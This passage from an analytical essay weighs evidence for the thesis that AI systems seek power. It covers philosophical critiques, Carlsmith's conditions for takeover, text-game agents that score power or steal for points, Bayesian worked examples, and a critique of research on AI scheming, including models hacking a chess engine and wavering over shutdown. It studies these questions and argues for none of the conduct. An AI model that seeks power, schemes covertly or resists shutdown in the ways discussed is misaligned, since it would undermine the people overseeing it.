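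Text games are closer to that second world. A player who accepts the crown loses the monastery, the farm and the ship, and no choice makes every ending available again. Tarsney's theory may make no prediction about such a game, so an annotated power score there, whether high or low, doesn't test the theory. In an experiment that redraws the points, the researcher would know the distribution the goals came from and could calculate how often each choice should be best.

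### From pursued to catastrophic

Most people pursue money, few rob banks, and almost nobody seeks control of the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would dislike ruling the world, not only because they expect to fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which argues for working on the problem, also raises the question of why capable humans aren't all dangerously power-seeking in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*.

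A common reply is that AI systems will have worse goals than people. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment can be as minor as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. He doesn't think the usual examples show misalignment that severe. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on most of human knowledge would make that mistake, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research.

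That refusal is weak evidence, because Hadshar's warning about models that merely echo their training data applies to moral objections as well as to a wish for power. But Thorstad's point about simple systems does apply to the text-game agents. An agent that keeps gathering coins when nothing is left to buy resembles the agent that collected keys.

Carlsmith, whose formulation of the argument Thorstad criticises, has since written that he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He now lists three kinds of condition for an AI to seek power in the way that people fear:

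- *Agency*: the system makes plans, acts on them, sticks to them, and considers plans that involve taking power.
- *Motivation*: it cares about the results of its actions, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- *Incentives*: taking power is better, all things considered, than its best alternative.

His example of the incentives is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company and then live on the run, with a 50% chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values keeping her job at 3, the money and the life that goes with it at 8, and getting caught at −10, and that lying and stealing lower the value of success by 2. The theft then has an expected value of 0.5 × (8 − 2) + 0.5 × (−10) = −2, which is less than 3, so she doesn't steal. The money would be useful to her whatever the odds, but she should steal it only if her chance of success is above about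 81%.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments avoided this problem by imagining an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and pick a route that didn't violate its scruples. Even weak convergence would then be enough, because taking over would only have to be slightly better than not. He finds that situation disturbingly plausible if AI progress is very rapid, but far from certain. In other situations, one has to examine the system's actual options and motives.

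The reward-only agents are almost the opposite of the system in those arguments. Their incentives favoured taking whatever led to points, since they had no moral constraints and little to lose. But they ranked the options on a menu by learned numbers and didn't compare plans, let alone plans for escaping anyone's control. The games also can't show how far an agent would go to gain power, because each game's author decides how much power there is to take and which characters resist.

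An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. The games' four power labels would record a player's influence over such friends but not whether anyone had lost power, so any score built from these labels is at best weak evidence about disempowerment.

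### How far a high score should move opinion

Games can support the usefulness claim better than the other convergence claims, and an example helps show how much support a high power score gives it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that power is useful for most goals in a particular game's world. If it is, a reward-only agent will probably get a high annotated power score, say with a probability of 90%. If it isn't, the agent may still get a high score, say with a probability of 80%, because games reward power.

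Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

new odds = 1 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

new probability = 1.125 / (1 + 1.125) ≈ 53%

A high score therefore raises a probability of 50% to only 53%. A low score would have had a probability of 10% if power was useful and 20% if it wasn't, so it would have lowered the same 50% to 33%. The test could therefore have weakened the case for the thesis much more than it could have strengthened it.

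The ten games were not independent tests of one general claim, because at least three came from one publisher and the researchers trained all the agents in the same way. If they had been independent, ten games with the same probabilities would have multiplied the odds by 1.125 ten times and brought the figure to about 76%. The benchmark's creators also selected the games in a way that makes a high score likely whichever view is right. If the probabilities were 95% and 93%, a high score would leave the figure at just over 50%.

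Moving the points to randomly drawn endings changes the calculation because the author's scoring no longer explains a high score. In the harbour example, an agent trained on redrawn endings buys the ship eight times in ten if the ship leads to most endings, but twice in ten if its only advantage was the points the author had given for owning it.

| Result | Probability if power is useful for most goals | Probability if it isn't | Even odds become |
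|---|---|---|---|
| High score on the author's points | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Low score on the author's points | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| One agent with redrawn points buys the ship | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| One agent with redrawn points doesn't buy it | 20% | 80% | 20% |

A single agent of this kind would be stronger evidence than all the existing scores for that game. If ten were trained on separate draws and seven bought the ship, the probability would be above 99%. Poor training would weaken the evidence but not eliminate it. If half the agents learned nothing, clicked at random and bought a ship one time in eight, one purchase would still raise the probability from 50% to 74%.

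These percentages all depend on invented inputs, and someone who thought that games rarely reward power would treat the existing scores as stronger evidence. With a 90% chance of a high score if the convergence claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false, a high score would raise even odds to 75%. The disagreement would then be about how games award points, which people can check in the achievement lists.

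Even near-certainty that power is useful for most goals would leave the larger claims uncertain. Suppose a reader gives the disempowerment claim a 10% chance if power is useful for most goals in general, and no chance otherwise. Raising the usefulness claim from 53% to 100% would raise the disempowerment claim from about 5% to 10%. An experiment on one game wouldn't raise the usefulness claim to 100%, because the experiment covers only a world that one author designed.

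### Strong theory, weak observation

In 2023, Hadshar judged the theory strong and the observations weak, partly after interviewing six researchers who work on existential risk from AI. Several said that experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned. One guessed that conceptual arguments accounted for 60% of the weight and examples for 40%, but admitted to "pulling this out of the air a little bit". Hadshar acknowledges that she interviewed no sceptics. She concluded that the evidence overall was concerning but inconclusive.

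The theoretical support looks weaker now than it did in her review, which cited the power-seeking theorems as proofs that the thesis holds for various kinds of AI system. Turner has since rejected the practical use of the original theorem, and Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney have each narrowed the conclusions that can be drawn from the formal work. The observational evidence has improved, mainly through experiments that vary whether a shortcut is useful.

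Hadshar suggested that the observational evidence might be weak because power-seeking requires more capable or more goal-directed systems than existed at the time. That may be right, but then the high scores of some very simple agents in the text games aren't examples of power-seeking in the relevant sense. A defender of the thesis can't dismiss negative results because the systems were too simple and still count these scores as support.

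*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is more critical of the experiments themselves. It compares research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had counted how often such pairs came up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all the signing of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs. Nim seemed to have learned that making lots of signs brought food.

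They find similar faults in the AI research: it relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory, and describes models as having thoughts and wishes without good reason. For example, one study of models playing chess against a strong program defined a "hack" so broadly that it included moves that were only unexpected, and might have been bad moves.

The text-game research avoids the first fault because it counts behaviour systematically. But it compares trained agents with random play, which controls for whether an agent was trained, while the dispute is about what the training rewarded. The rival explanation, much like Terrace's, is that the agent takes power because doing so earns points. The way to control for that is to change which actions earn points. Some of the descriptions are also imprecise, such as the 2023 statement that trained agents are "less averse" to power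 than a player that chooses at random.

Summerfield and colleagues themselves describe the thesis loosely. They say that a model can best satisfy *whatever* objective it has by gathering power and resources, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's "wide range". They add that gathering power and resources maximises return averaged over all possible reward functions. This average is close to the definition of POWER, which an optimal agent need not seek.

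One of their suggestions, which would work well in a text game, is to test whether a model that wavers between continuing a task and shutting down would waver in the same way between two desserts, given equally contradictory instructions. If it would, the result is alarming because of how the choice is described. In the harbour game, the shipowner could ask for a dozen library stamps instead of money. A reward-trained agent should learn to collect the stamps for the same reason it learned to steal, and through the same kind of updates, but its annotated power would hardly rise.
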